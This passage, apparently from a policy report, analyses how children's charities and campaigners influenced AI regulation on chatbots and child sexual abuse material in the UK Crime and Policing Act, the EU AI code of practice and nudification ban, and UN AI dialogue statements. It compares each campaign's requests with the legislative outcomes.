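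Kidron instead proposed new criminal offences covering chatbots that produced specified harmful material, including advice on terrorism. Companies would also have committed an offence by supplying a chatbot without assessing these risks or reducing those they found. She cited research by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan shootings in the United States. The Lords passed the terrorism amendment by 203 votes to 148, as de Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*.

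Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, objected that the offences did not require a company to have known about the harm or intended it, and that they would have applied only to companies based in the UK. The UK limit is a serious problem because most of the best-known chatbots come from American companies. Peers also approved the government's own power, by 83 votes to 64, so for a time the bill contained both approaches.

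The government then used its majority in the Commons to replace Kidron's offences with a commitment to report on progress by the end of the year. On 16 April she asked the Lords to insist on her version and lost by 121 to 115, according to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records her complaint that ministers had agreed to meet her only after tabling their alternative. The bill became law on 29 April.

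| Request | Supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI models adapted to make CSAM | IWF | In the Act, but not in force by August 2026 |
| Let authorised testers check models for CSAM | IWF and NSPCC welcomed the government's proposal | A power to make regulations |
| Require risk assessments for CSAM | Kidron; the charities wanted a similar duty | Rejected by 145 votes to 121 |
| Ban nudification tools | Children's Commissioner, Bertin | A ban on making or supplying them, in force since June 2026 |
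| Bring all chatbots under the Online Safety Act | Children's Commissioner, Kidron | A power to make regulations |
| Make it a crime to supply an unsafe chatbot | Kidron | Passed by the Lords, then removed |

### How much the scandal explains

The outcry over Grok is the most likely reason the government promised to regulate chatbots when it did. Kidron's proposal had been before Parliament for months, but the promise came within weeks of the outcry. Starmer himself linked the promise to Grok, saying the government's action on Grok had shown that "no platform gets a free pass".

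The campaigners' contribution is harder to measure. They had identified the gap in the law and drafted a way to close it before most people had heard of the problem. Kingdon's theory would predict that this preparation mattered once a policy window opened. But a government facing that much public anger would probably have found the gap anyway.

In the government's *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, Hanson and Levitt (2026) explain the origins of several late amendments. They say that the government identified the chatbot gap through work with Ofcom, but they credit amendments tabled by Kidron for another change, which helps to preserve a child's social media data after the child dies. Ministers were evidently willing to acknowledge her influence in at least one case, so their failure to do so on chatbots is weak evidence that she mattered less there. However, they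 also had a reason to play down her role, because they were about to vote against her.

The Grok scandal cannot explain the testing power, which the government had announced two months earlier. Amendment 209 was defeated just after the scandal, even though it dealt with almost the same harm. The campaigners' request to cover chatbots did better after the scandal, but their request for compulsory risk assessments still failed. Public anger made ministers more willing to act, but it did not make them accept the campaigners' preferred method.

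### The Wilton Park dialogue

The NSPCC has also tried to influence policy by working with officials. From 20 to 22 April 2026, it and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology held a policy dialogue on children and AI through Wilton Park, which organises private policy discussions and has links to the Foreign Office. Common Sense Media, the American group that had negotiated with OpenAI in California, supported the event. Technology companies, regulators, civil society organisations and a group of young people took part.

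At such a meeting, a charity can learn a lot about what officials and companies think and tell them what it hears from children. For example, participants heard that counselling sessions about AI at Childline, the NSPCC's helpline for children, had risen by 200%. Young people said they distrusted both government and technology companies, and that the same few people kept being invited to speak for their generation.

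The suggestions in Wilton Park's *Childhood in the age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) vary a good deal in ambition. Some would bind companies:

- urgent and binding regulation of AI
- safety tests for AI products before young people can use them
- a named person in each technology company with responsibility for children's safety

Other suggestions would create new bodies or guidance, such as a national youth forum, a youth AI safety institute and a child-friendly quality mark for AI products. The proposed next steps were milder than the suggestions. They included the forum, the institute, a set of principles and more conversation, but not binding regulation or compulsory tests.

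It is hard to credit the dialogue with any change in policy so far. The dialogue began four days after the final Lords vote on chatbots, too late to affect the Act. The report appeared in July with a notice that it reflected the rapporteur's interpretation and was not government policy. The technology department's partnership in the event did not commit it to any of the suggestions.

In June the government proposed child-safety protections built into phones and other devices. Peers discussed these in Westminster Brief's *Digital Safety*. Participants in the Wilton Park dialogue had also wanted safety measures on devices. But the government was already running a consultation on children's lives online, which received 70,000 responses, and in February it had listed tighter safeguards on sharing nude images among its options. The dialogue may have reinforced an idea officials already had.

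The NSPCC's efforts may still have been worthwhile, since relationships often take years to produce anything. The IWF had been working on abuse imagery for three decades before ministers proposed to make it an official tester.

### The AI bill that has not appeared

Labour's 2024 manifesto included a commitment on the safe development and use of frontier models. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness later told a committee that ministers had described the planned bill as about "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. Keir Starmer left office without introducing the bill, and his successor, Andy Burnham, has not introduced one either.

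Several groups and politicians now want an AI bill, but they have different bills in mind:

| Proposal | What the bill would mainly do | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's commitment, 2024 | Make frontier models safer | No bill published |
| IWF, March 2026 | Require tests and other safeguards against CSAM before release | No bill published |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | Protect people from discrimination, misuse of personal data and a lack of remedies | Government reply overdue |
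| Alex Sobel's private member's bill | Ban artificial superintelligence | Introduced without government support |

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, took written evidence until September 2025 and was still hearing witnesses in February 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. Its report, published in September 2026, called for new AI legislation. Select committee recommendations can attract attention and oblige ministers to respond, but they cannot make the government legislate.

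A bill from Sobel, a Labour MP, would ban the development and use of AI systems powerful enough to cause serious damage to the UK's security. It would also let the government monitor and restrict the technologies that might lead to them. Private members' bills rarely become law without government help. Mondaq judged that this one was unlikely to get much further, though it might put pressure on ministers.

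On 1 December 2026 ten organisations and experts wrote to Burnham asking for a bill based on human rights. Their letter, published as Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), complained that the government had missed its deadline of 14 November to answer the committee. It contained five demands:

1. Legal duties for everyone involved in an AI system, from development to use.
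2. A ban on AI technologies that are incompatible with human rights.
3. An independent regulator with enough power and money.
4. Ratification of the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights.
5. No exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights.

Most of the signatories work on technology, privacy or the law. Action for Race Equality and the Trade Justice Movement look closest to non-specialist groups. The children's digital rights group 5Rights Foundation signed through its head of technology. Neither the IWF nor the NSPCC signed.

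The letter's examples are mostly about how organisations use AI, including in decisions on welfare and asylum. The first demand would also cover developers, so the bill could affect frontier models. But the signatories did not ask for tests for weapons misuse or loss of control, and a government could do much of what the letter asks without addressing those risks.

Burnham had set out his position the day before. In a statement from his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), he called for an international agreement that humans must always control AI. He plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on this when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). The letter came after his statement, so it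 cannot have influenced it, and whether it will influence what he does next is not yet known.

The government has a plausible reason to wait, since most frontier developers are based abroad and a British law might push them to launch elsewhere first. But relying on cooperation also has drawbacks. Mondaq reports that Anthropic decided not to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI institute for testing before release. The institute can do little about this if companies have no duty to take part. The NSPCC and the IWF had made the same point about voluntary tests for CSAM.

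### Why the narrow requests did better

The simplest explanation is that a government can grant a narrow request without deciding how to regulate AI as a whole. A minister who protects authorised testers from prosecution does not have to choose a computing threshold, set up a regulator or define human control. The request for this protection also came with evidence specific to it. By contrast, supporters of an AI bill disagree about its purpose, so ministers could publish one and still disappoint most of the people who asked for it.

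Narrowness cannot be the whole explanation, because amendment 209 was narrow too. It concerned the same abuse images as the testing power, and the charities supported the same aim. The main difference was that amendment 209 would have required companies to do what the testing power only allowed. The government similarly preferred a power to regulate chatbots over Kidron's immediate offences. California's governor also chose the less demanding bill in each pair compared earlier, which suggests that the burden on companies matters at least as much as the breadth of the subject.

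Ministers do accept some binding rules. The Act bans nudification tools and CSAM generators outright. Those bans fall mainly on people who make or distribute abusive tools, which few respectable companies would defend. The Home Office said its ban on CSAM generators would not criminalise ordinary AI developers. A duty to assess every general-purpose model, however, would have affected the companies that the government hopes will invest in Britain.

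The narrow requests could also be added to an existing bill, the Crime and Policing Bill. The Lords made 532 amendments to it, and the government opposed only 27, according to the House of Commons Library (2026). A campaigner who won over the minister could therefore get a new clause into law within months. A separate AI bill needs its own place in the legislative programme. Mondaq does not expect the next King's Speech, in which the government announces its bills, until late 2027 at the earliest.

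The charities may have succeeded mainly where ministers had already decided to act. An earlier testing clause supports this view, as does the government's refusal to go further when Kidron pressed it. If so, the IWF's evidence made a policy easier to write and defend but did not change what ministers wanted. The available sources do not show whether the bans or the testing power would have come later or been weaker without that evidence.

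A charity that helps win a new power for ministers can also press them to use it. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which became law on the same day as the Crime and Policing Act, includes powers to restrict children's access to online services. Osborne Clarke notes that the secretary of state "must", rather than "may", use these powers after the consultation. The government must report on progress within three months and put regulations before Parliament within a year. Section 111, which covers testers, has no such deadline. A children's charity could ask for one without technical knowledge of image generators.

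## Case evidence from the European Union: a code of practice and a ban

Since 2025, children's groups have tried twice to get EU rules on AI to address CSAM and fake intimate images. They first sought changes to a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most capable models, and got part of what they wanted. In 2026 a larger coalition asked for a ban on nudification tools, and the EU adopted one that also covers general-purpose chatbots without adequate safeguards. 5Rights Foundation, which works on children's rights online, is the only organisation to have signed the main letter in both campaigns.

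### A code with a thousand contributors

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty.

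Thirteen independent experts, chosen by the Commission's AI Office, wrote the drafts. The Commission counts over 1,000 contributors from companies, universities and civil society, while *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gasiola, 2025) reports more than 1,400. Most contributed in writing. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The experts also led four working groups and held separate workshops with AI companies.

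A group without technical staff could therefore take part, but its comments would be among several hundred. Companies had more direct access. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation with its own expert in the process, complains in *GPAI Code of Practice* that the last stages included several closed-door workshops with developers. The experts needed to know whether companies could follow the code, but the workshops also let companies argue for weaker duties without civil society in the room.

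### What the third draft made optional

The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, and contributors had until 30 March to comment. It divided risks into two lists. Every developer had to assess four "selected" risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

The other list was optional. It included CSAM, intimate images made without consent, discrimination, privacy, threats to democracy and environmental damage. Discrimination had been compulsory in the previous draft, as Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) point out in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*.

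The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, explains the optional list in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). A developer had to consider a listed risk if it was reasonably foreseeable, but had to select it for further assessment only if it was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. The AI Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

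Suppose a company trains a frontier model that can produce abuse images, but offenders can already make similar images with a much weaker model. The company could conclude that the risk is not specific to its advanced model and assess it no further, even if the new model would reach far more people.

That early decision would also affect the later safeguards. Developers had to define an unacceptable level of risk only for the risks they had selected. Outside assessors would also check those risks, but they did not have to check whether the developer had left any out.

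### The March letter and the drafters' reasons

In late March 2025, sixteen organisations and individuals wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Most signatories of the letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), work on technology or digital rights, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and CDT's European office. 5Rights was the only children's organisation, and the European Writers' Council was the closest to a non-specialist group. The letter is therefore mostly evidence of what groups with AI staff can do.

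The signatories wanted the code's list of types of systemic risk to include CSAM, intimate images made without consent, and risks to fundamental rights. They replied to three reasons that the drafters had given for making these optional:

| The drafters' reason | The signatories' reply |
|---|---|
| Compliance is easier if the code builds on safety frameworks that companies already use | All but one of the frameworks the drafters cited failed to deal properly with human rights and CSAM |
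| These risks arise in finished products, so the companies that build the products should handle them | Training and fine-tuning the model also create the risks, and the Act covers a model's whole life |
| A systemic risk must result from high-impact capabilities | The Act also covers risks that are large because so many people use a model |

The reply about existing frameworks is convincing, because a code based on what companies already do will have the same gaps. The reply about products is strong for CSAM in particular. A company that builds an app can filter the app's output, but usually only the model's developer can inspect and clean the training data. Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors cite LAION-5B, a dataset in which outside researchers were able to find abuse images only because it was open.

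The dispute over capabilities is harder to settle because the Act's definition partly supports both sides. It describes systemic risk as "specific to" high-impact capabilities, which favours the drafters. But it also includes negative effects on fundamental rights, and the Act's preamble lists discrimination and illegal content as examples.

CDT also made an argument using the drafters' own test. It cited research in which larger models became more prejudiced against African-American English even as they got better at understanding it. If so, the risk of discrimination grows with a model's capabilities. This helps the case for including discrimination but not the case for including CSAM, which weaker models can also produce.

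The drafters had also argued that other laws would deal with the optional risks better. CDT replied that those laws had gaps. The Digital Services Act, for instance, requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to finished AI systems, not to the models they are built on.

### What changed in the final code

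The Commission received the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) on 10 July 2025. The table compares the final code's list of risks with the third draft's.

| Clause | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that developers must always assess | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | The same four |
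| CSAM, intimate images, discrimination, privacy | Optional | Developers "will draw upon" them when listing possible systemic risks |
| Wider social risks | Optional, including the environment, democracy and financial stability | Same status as CSAM; the list now includes public mental health and concentration of power |
| Test for treating any other risk as systemic | Must be specific to high-impact capabilities | Must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale |

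Under the final code, a developer first lists the risks its model might pose, using the examples in the code. It then analyses their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. Only for systemic risks does it develop detailed scenarios, run tests and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The four specified risks go through these later stages automatically.

The signatories got the wording they had asked for, since CSAM now appears in the list of types of risk. But a developer that has considered CSAM can still decide that it is not a systemic risk of its model. ALLAI welcomed the final text for no longer treating risks to fundamental rights as secondary. This seems too generous, because those risks still have to pass a test that the four specified risks do not. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video, says in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that the final version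 is more balanced than the earlier drafts, but that companies' interests still came before civil society's requests on fundamental rights.

The change has some practical value. A developer can no longer ignore the risk of CSAM and must report to the AI Office on how it carried out the process, so officials can question a developer that leaves the risk out without a good reason. Under the code, developers must also consider whether a risk grows with a model's reach, though the risk must still be linked to the model's capabilities.

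The drafters could hardly have removed that link, because it comes from the AI Act itself. They could interpret the Act more generously, but only the European Parliament and the Council could change the definition.

### Two letters and one change

The lead negotiators of the AI Act had also written to Virkkunen, in a letter published on 25 March. They included the lead members of the European Parliament from several parties and a representative of Spain, which had chaired the Council during the negotiations. Like the campaigners, they argued that systemic risks can come from more than a model's high-impact capabilities.

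The negotiators' letter is probably the stronger explanation for the change, because the dispute was over what the Act meant and they had negotiated its wording. The campaigners recognised this, citing the negotiators' letter in their own. Many other participants objected too. CAIDP, a digital policy group with members in three of the working groups, told the AI Office that the draft was moving further from the spirit of the Act.

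The final text doesn't help to separate the effects of the two letters. If the drafters had made CSAM compulsory but left the environment and democracy optional, that would have pointed to the influence of the children's campaign. Instead they moved the whole optional list together, as one would expect if they had accepted a general argument about the Act.

The campaigners did have some links to the negotiators, however. Laura Caroli, who had helped to write the Act as a parliamentary staffer, wrote her article with Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT and the academic David Evan Harris, both members of the working group on the code. Such contacts may have helped campaigners alert the negotiators to the problem, but there is no direct evidence of this. The March letter probably added some weight to an objection that already had powerful supporters.

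### How the ban got into the AI Act

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. The proposal contained no ban on nudification tools, but it gave members of the European Parliament (MEPs) a chance to add one. The Grok scandal broke in January, while they were working on the bill.

On 23 February 2026, 70 organisations and 14 individuals wrote to the two parliamentary committees in charge of the bill. Many signatories to *Children's Rights in the Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) look like non-specialist groups, including foster-care associations, national child-welfare unions, Mental Health Europe and Don Bosco International, a Catholic organisation that works with young people. 5Rights, which led the coalition, had experience of AI law that most of the others probably lacked.

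The coalition wanted a ban on nudification tools and functions. It also wanted general-purpose AI providers to have a duty to prevent sexualised images and to face criminal penalties if they failed. A footnote listed the articles of the AI Act that MEPs would need to amend.

The bill then moved quickly:

1. In March, Parliament settled its negotiating position, which included the ban.
2. In May, Parliament and the Council agreed on a text.
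3. On 16 June, Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.
4. On 29 June, the Council adopted it.
5. On 27 July, the law entered into force, with the ban to apply from 2 December.

The coalition sent its letter only a few weeks before Parliament settled its position. The letter asked MEPs to "stand firm" and referred to the "final compromise amendments", which suggests that the committees had nearly finished and that many members already agreed with the signatories. So the letter is more likely to have helped allies keep the ban in the text than to have given them the idea. This would fit Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory.

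Child Helpline International, a network of children's helplines that also signed the letter, campaigned for the ban through meetings. It had already joined the Internet Watch Foundation and five other organisations in calling for a worldwide ban on nudification apps. In *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), its policy officer Fabiola Bas Palomares describes how her team took that campaign to EU decision-makers and told them what it had heard from children and survivors.

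The network could also cite a 2025 study in 11 countries by UNICEF, Interpol and the children's organisation ECPAT, which estimated that 1 in 25 children had said someone had turned images of them into sexual deepfakes. But Bas Palomares doesn't name the officials her team met or identify a clause that changed afterwards, so her account is good evidence that the network had access but weaker evidence that it had influence.

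### Why the ban covers general-purpose chatbots

A ban on apps designed for undressing people would have missed Grok, which xAI did not sell for that purpose. The EU therefore wrote a ban that depends on what a system can do as well as what it is for. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers realistic intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and it covers CSAM. A company may not put an AI system on the EU market in either of two cases:

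- The system's intended purpose is to produce such material.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A general chatbot that undresses people in photos on request could fall under the second case. The company could keep it on the market by adding effective safeguards. An image generator that produces such images only after someone has substantially retrained it would probably fall outside the ban.

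The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes safeguards companies can use, such as cleaning training data, training a model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to reports of abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" the chance of it. This standard should rise as the technology improves, but companies and regulators may well disagree about what is sufficient.

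Organisations that use AI systems have a narrower duty. They break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making the banned material, so a newspaper does not break it by illustrating articles with a poorly protected image generator.

The EU also dealt with the testing problem that had led Britain to create a special legal power. According to the preamble, the ban on CSAM systems should not prevent legitimate tests of whether a system complies. But the exception depends on a defence in national law, so testers still have to check that the country's criminal law allows their work.

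For CSAM and intimate images, the ban is much stronger than the code of practice. Under the code, a developer can consider the risk and decide that it is not systemic, whereas the ban requires safeguards on any system that could foreseeably produce the material. In a sense this supports the code's drafters, who had argued that rules on finished systems would handle these risks better. CDT was right that the existing rules had a gap, and the 2026 law filled it for sexual images but not for discrimination or privacy.

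### What the same law delayed or weakened

The coalition's other requests had mixed results:

| Request in February 2026 | Result in the final law |
|---|---|
| Ban nudification tools and functions | Met, including for general systems without adequate safeguards |
| Criminal penalties for providers | Left to national law |
| Keep the duty to register AI systems that may affect children | Mostly met: registration stays, but companies provide less information |
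| Keep children's data out of work to detect and correct bias | Not met: the new rule has no exception for children |
| Keep the original timetable for systems that affect children | Not met: duties on high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |

High-risk systems include many used in education, healthcare and law enforcement, so the delay affects decisions about children that are unrelated to sexual images. The law also softened the duty to train staff. Companies that supply or use AI must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that this is still more than a purely voluntary approach.

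The coalition had a reasonable objection to the rule on children's data, since children can seldom give meaningful consent to its use. But excluding the data completely could make it harder to find out whether, for example, school software treats disabled children unfairly. The final rule lets companies use sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary and no other data would work. They must delete it afterwards.

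The ban may have made the rest of the package easier to defend. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Arba Kokalari, one of the bill's two lead MEPs, celebrated "pressing the pause button" on the Act and then mentioned the ban on CSAM systems. This resembles the carve-out problem in the United States, where politicians used exceptions for child safety to defend a wider bill. The 423 votes in favour are a poor measure of support for the ban alone, because MEPs had to vote on the ban and the delays together.

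The coalition objected to the delays in February, and 5Rights criticised them again after the agreement, so the coalition did not keep quiet about them in return for the ban. However, there is no sign that its signatories could have stopped the delays, or that MEPs would have kept the original timetable if nobody had asked for a ban.

### Who takes the credit

In *5Rights' Coalition help secure EU ban on nudifying AI but gaps remain*, 5Rights presents the ban as the result of months of advocacy that it led. Child Helpline International also attributes the agreement to sustained work by child rights organisations, but credits "brave policymaking" too.

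Neither Kokalari nor Michael McNamara, the other lead MEP, mentions a campaign group in their published statements. McNamara called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" after the May agreement, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. In June he said he was proud that Parliament had fought for it. The law's preamble attributes the ban to the spread of AI systems that generate the material.

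Both sides have reasons to exaggerate their own part. A charity needs to show donors and members what it achieved, and a politician gains little by saying that a lobby group wrote the policy. Both accounts can also be true, because Parliament could have fought for a ban that campaigners helped design.

The coalition asked for a ban that went beyond dedicated apps, and the final text closely matches that request. But the Grok scandal had already shown why a broader ban was necessary, and a competent parliamentary lawyer could have reached the same answer without the coalition.

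The registration rule may be better evidence that campaigners made a difference. The AI Act requires companies to register a system in a public database if it is used in a sensitive area, such as education, but they decide it is not high-risk. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement. 5Rights and many other civil society groups objected, and Parliament and the Council kept it, calling registration crucial for "public accountability". No comparable scandal explains their decision. Regulators may have wanted the database for their own work, though, so the groups were probably not the only cause.

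### Why the ban went further than the code

The campaigners' precise legal drafting helps to explain the ban, but precision did not guarantee success. In the same letter, they named Article 4a and asked MEPs to exclude children's data from it, but that request failed. The March 2025 letter also specified which risks should move to which list.

A bigger difference was that the MEPs had an open bill that could change the law, while the code's drafters could only interpret it. A group that had made the same request to the drafters could not have got a ban, however good its evidence was.

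The drafters also needed companies to cooperate. The March signatories feared that the experts were under "huge pressure" to weaken the code so that more companies would sign. ALLAI reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the final version, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. By contrast, a company can opt out of a ban only by leaving the EU market.

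The Grok scandal made the harm easy to understand and gave politicians a reason to act quickly. The campaign on the code had no comparable scandal. Yet British ministers faced the same scandal as the EU and mostly gave themselves the power to regulate chatbots later, so public anger can't fully explain why the EU imposed a duty at once. The European Parliament had bargaining power because it could add its own demands to a bill that the Commission and many companies wanted.

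Few companies had an obvious reason to defend nudification tools in public. The agreement slipped from late April to May, but the dispute that delayed it was about product safety rules, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). By contrast, a duty to assess every risk to fundamental rights would have added work for every frontier developer, and the developers had their own workshops with the code's drafters.

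Neither campaign changed how the code deals with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The organisations mostly won changes on the subjects they knew about, as one would expect if policymakers value them for that knowledge.

The AI Office will matter for both sets of rules, because the 2026 law also makes it responsible, with some exceptions, for AI systems that a company builds on its own models. A children's helpline can contribute without knowing how a model works. Under the ban, a company's safeguards must be able to correct "observed or reported misuse". A helpline that reports a chatbot's failure to the company therefore gives the company a specific problem to fix and the AI Office a way to check whether the company fixed it.

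## Case evidence from international statements and long campaigns

Most of the letters in the American, British and European cases dealt with a bill or draft that someone could amend. Groups also sign statements to governments in general that are not tied to a particular clause or vote. The organisers usually hope to make a subject more prominent so that governments act on it later. Whether this works is harder to check than whether a clause changed, but two recent statements and a long campaign against autonomous weapons provide some evidence.

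### Ten measures for the UN's first AI dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a yearly meeting on AI. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first one, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments use the meeting to exchange ideas, not to negotiate treaties.

5Rights, which had led the coalition for the EU's nudification ban, organised a joint statement for the occasion, *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*. Save the Children, Plan International, World Vision and Amnesty International signed it, as did many small children's organisations in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Most signatories look like non-specialist groups. All the signatories wanted governments to keep AI systems away from children unless the systems respect children's rights and have been independently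 shown to be safe. The table sets the ten measures they called for beside the closest response from UN officials and governments that week.

| Measure | What the signatories wanted laws to do | Closest response in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Precertification | Make companies prove that a system is safe for children before selling it | The UN secretary-general called for child-specific tests with independent oversight |
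| No exploitation | Ban manipulative design and restrict training on children's data | The secretary-general said no company should let its AI make sexual images of children |
| Accountability | Hold companies responsible for violations of children's rights | No specific commitment |
| Surveillance | End unlawful monitoring, especially in schools and care | No specific commitment |
| Oversight | Make companies meet high standards and check that they do | Partly covered by the proposed tests |
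| Loopholes | Stop companies from exploiting weaker rules in some countries | UNICEF offered to help turn separate national efforts into common standards |
| Transparency | Require terms of service that children can understand | No specific commitment |
| Redress | Give children and parents prompt remedies | No specific commitment |
| Participation | Involve children in designing and governing AI | A new coalition of governments promised to do so |
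| Understanding | Teach children about AI's uses and limits | No specific commitment |

The first measure is the most demanding. The signatories wanted proof of safety as a condition of sale for any system that affects children, which would probably include general-purpose chatbots. California's Adam's Law, by comparison, requires companies to assess risks to children before release. None of the ten measures deals with weapons or loss of control.

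The signatories left governments to decide many details, including who would certify a system, what tests it would have to pass and whether a model would need a new certificate after each update. A minister could support all ten measures in a speech without deciding any of them. The request for a ban on nudification tools, by contrast, came with a list of articles to amend.

### Counting the signatories

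Published counts of the signatories varied. Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe for children* (2026), a press release dated 6 July, put the number at more than 50 organisations and experts. 5Rights Foundation's nearly identical release, *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children*, put it at more than 100. The lower figure was probably already out of date, because Euronews' *International group calls for AI safety measures for children* (2026) reported more than 100 groups on the morning of 6 July.

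Many of the higher counts counted individual signatories as organisations. An earlier version of the list, from 5Rights Foundation (2026), has 88 organisations and 37 individuals. The later version has 89 organisations and 38 individuals, or 127 names in all. Two foundations seem to appear twice under slightly different names, and several of the individuals work for organisations that also signed, including 5Rights' executive director. CRIN, a children's rights network that signed, still refers to more than 100 organisations in *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*.

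A government would not learn much more from 127 names than from 50 if one organiser recruited them all. The range of countries may be more informative, because a minister in Nepal or Chile can see that organisations in their own country care about the subject. A letter from London would not show that.

### What the official outcome took up

The Dialogue's official outcome was a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" they identified: AI's promise for development; gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills; human rights; and international cooperation.

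In the third area, the co-chairs wrote that protecting children from AI-related harms "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle". None of the four areas includes any of the ten measures, so a government could consider the harms to children and still let companies release untested products.

Even so, children are the only group of people that the co-chairs singled out there. Other campaigners did less well. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions working on digital rights, gender and the Global South asked that the summary support bans or moratoria on several uses of AI, including social scoring and systems that meaningfully increase the threat from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the latter a frontier risk. The four areas contain no bans. The coalitions also complained that they had few chances to talk directly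 with governments.

Something other than the statement could explain why children did better. The Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, was also president of the executive board of UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, according to UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), so one of the two people who wrote the summary already had a reason to mention children.

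On other subjects the summary was closer to what governments wanted. Governments and other contributors had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only type of contributor to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. The co-chairs gave one whole area and part of another to capacity-building.

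### The secretary-general's pledge and the children's coalition

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, his opening speech, went further than the co-chairs. He called for an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for any system a child can reach:

- Companies should test the system for risks to children, under independent oversight, before they deploy it.
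- They should not allow it to generate sexual images of children, and should detect, report and remove such images.
- The system should stop when a child shows signs of distress and connect the child to human support.

The first rule resembles precertification. But Guterres spoke on the day 5Rights publicised the statement, so the statement is very unlikely to have given him the idea. An earlier document is a more likely source. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Children are not test subjects*, 13 UN agencies and international organisations endorsed a joint statement on AI and children's rights after a year of work led by 5Rights. They agreed that AI systems must never interact with children without rigorous testing.

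Some of the language is also similar. At the signing of that earlier document, Baroness Kidron, 5Rights' honorary president, complained that companies were making children "guinea pigs in the global AI race". Guterres said that no child should be "a guinea pig for unregulated AI". But his advisory body had concluded in September 2024 that nobody should use children as subjects for AI experiments, so he could have got the idea from inside the UN. If 5Rights did influence him, it was probably through its year of work with UN agencies, which is closer to a policy relationship than to a public statement.

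On 7 July several governments and UN agencies launched the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. 5Rights Foundation's *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit* calls the new push by governments a "direct outcome" of 5Rights' advocacy. Three other accounts of the coalition do not mention 5Rights. La Moncloa's *Spain spearheads an international coalition to protect children* (2026), from the Spanish prime minister's office, presents the coalition as a Spanish proposal. The French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) says the coalition builds on France's G7 presidency, and UNICEF describes a joint effort with both countries.

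Spain already had the support of France, Kenya and the EU when it announced the coalition on 6 July, so diplomats must have been working on it before the July statement came out. Years of advocacy by 5Rights and others may have made them more receptive, but the timing rules out the statement as the main cause.

The coalition's members also promised much less than the signatories had asked for. They agreed to share evidence, develop practical guidance and take account of children's views, but did not commit to passing any laws. UN News' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) lists 17 member countries, and the French list adds Malta. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, are on neither list.

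### The Statement on Superintelligence

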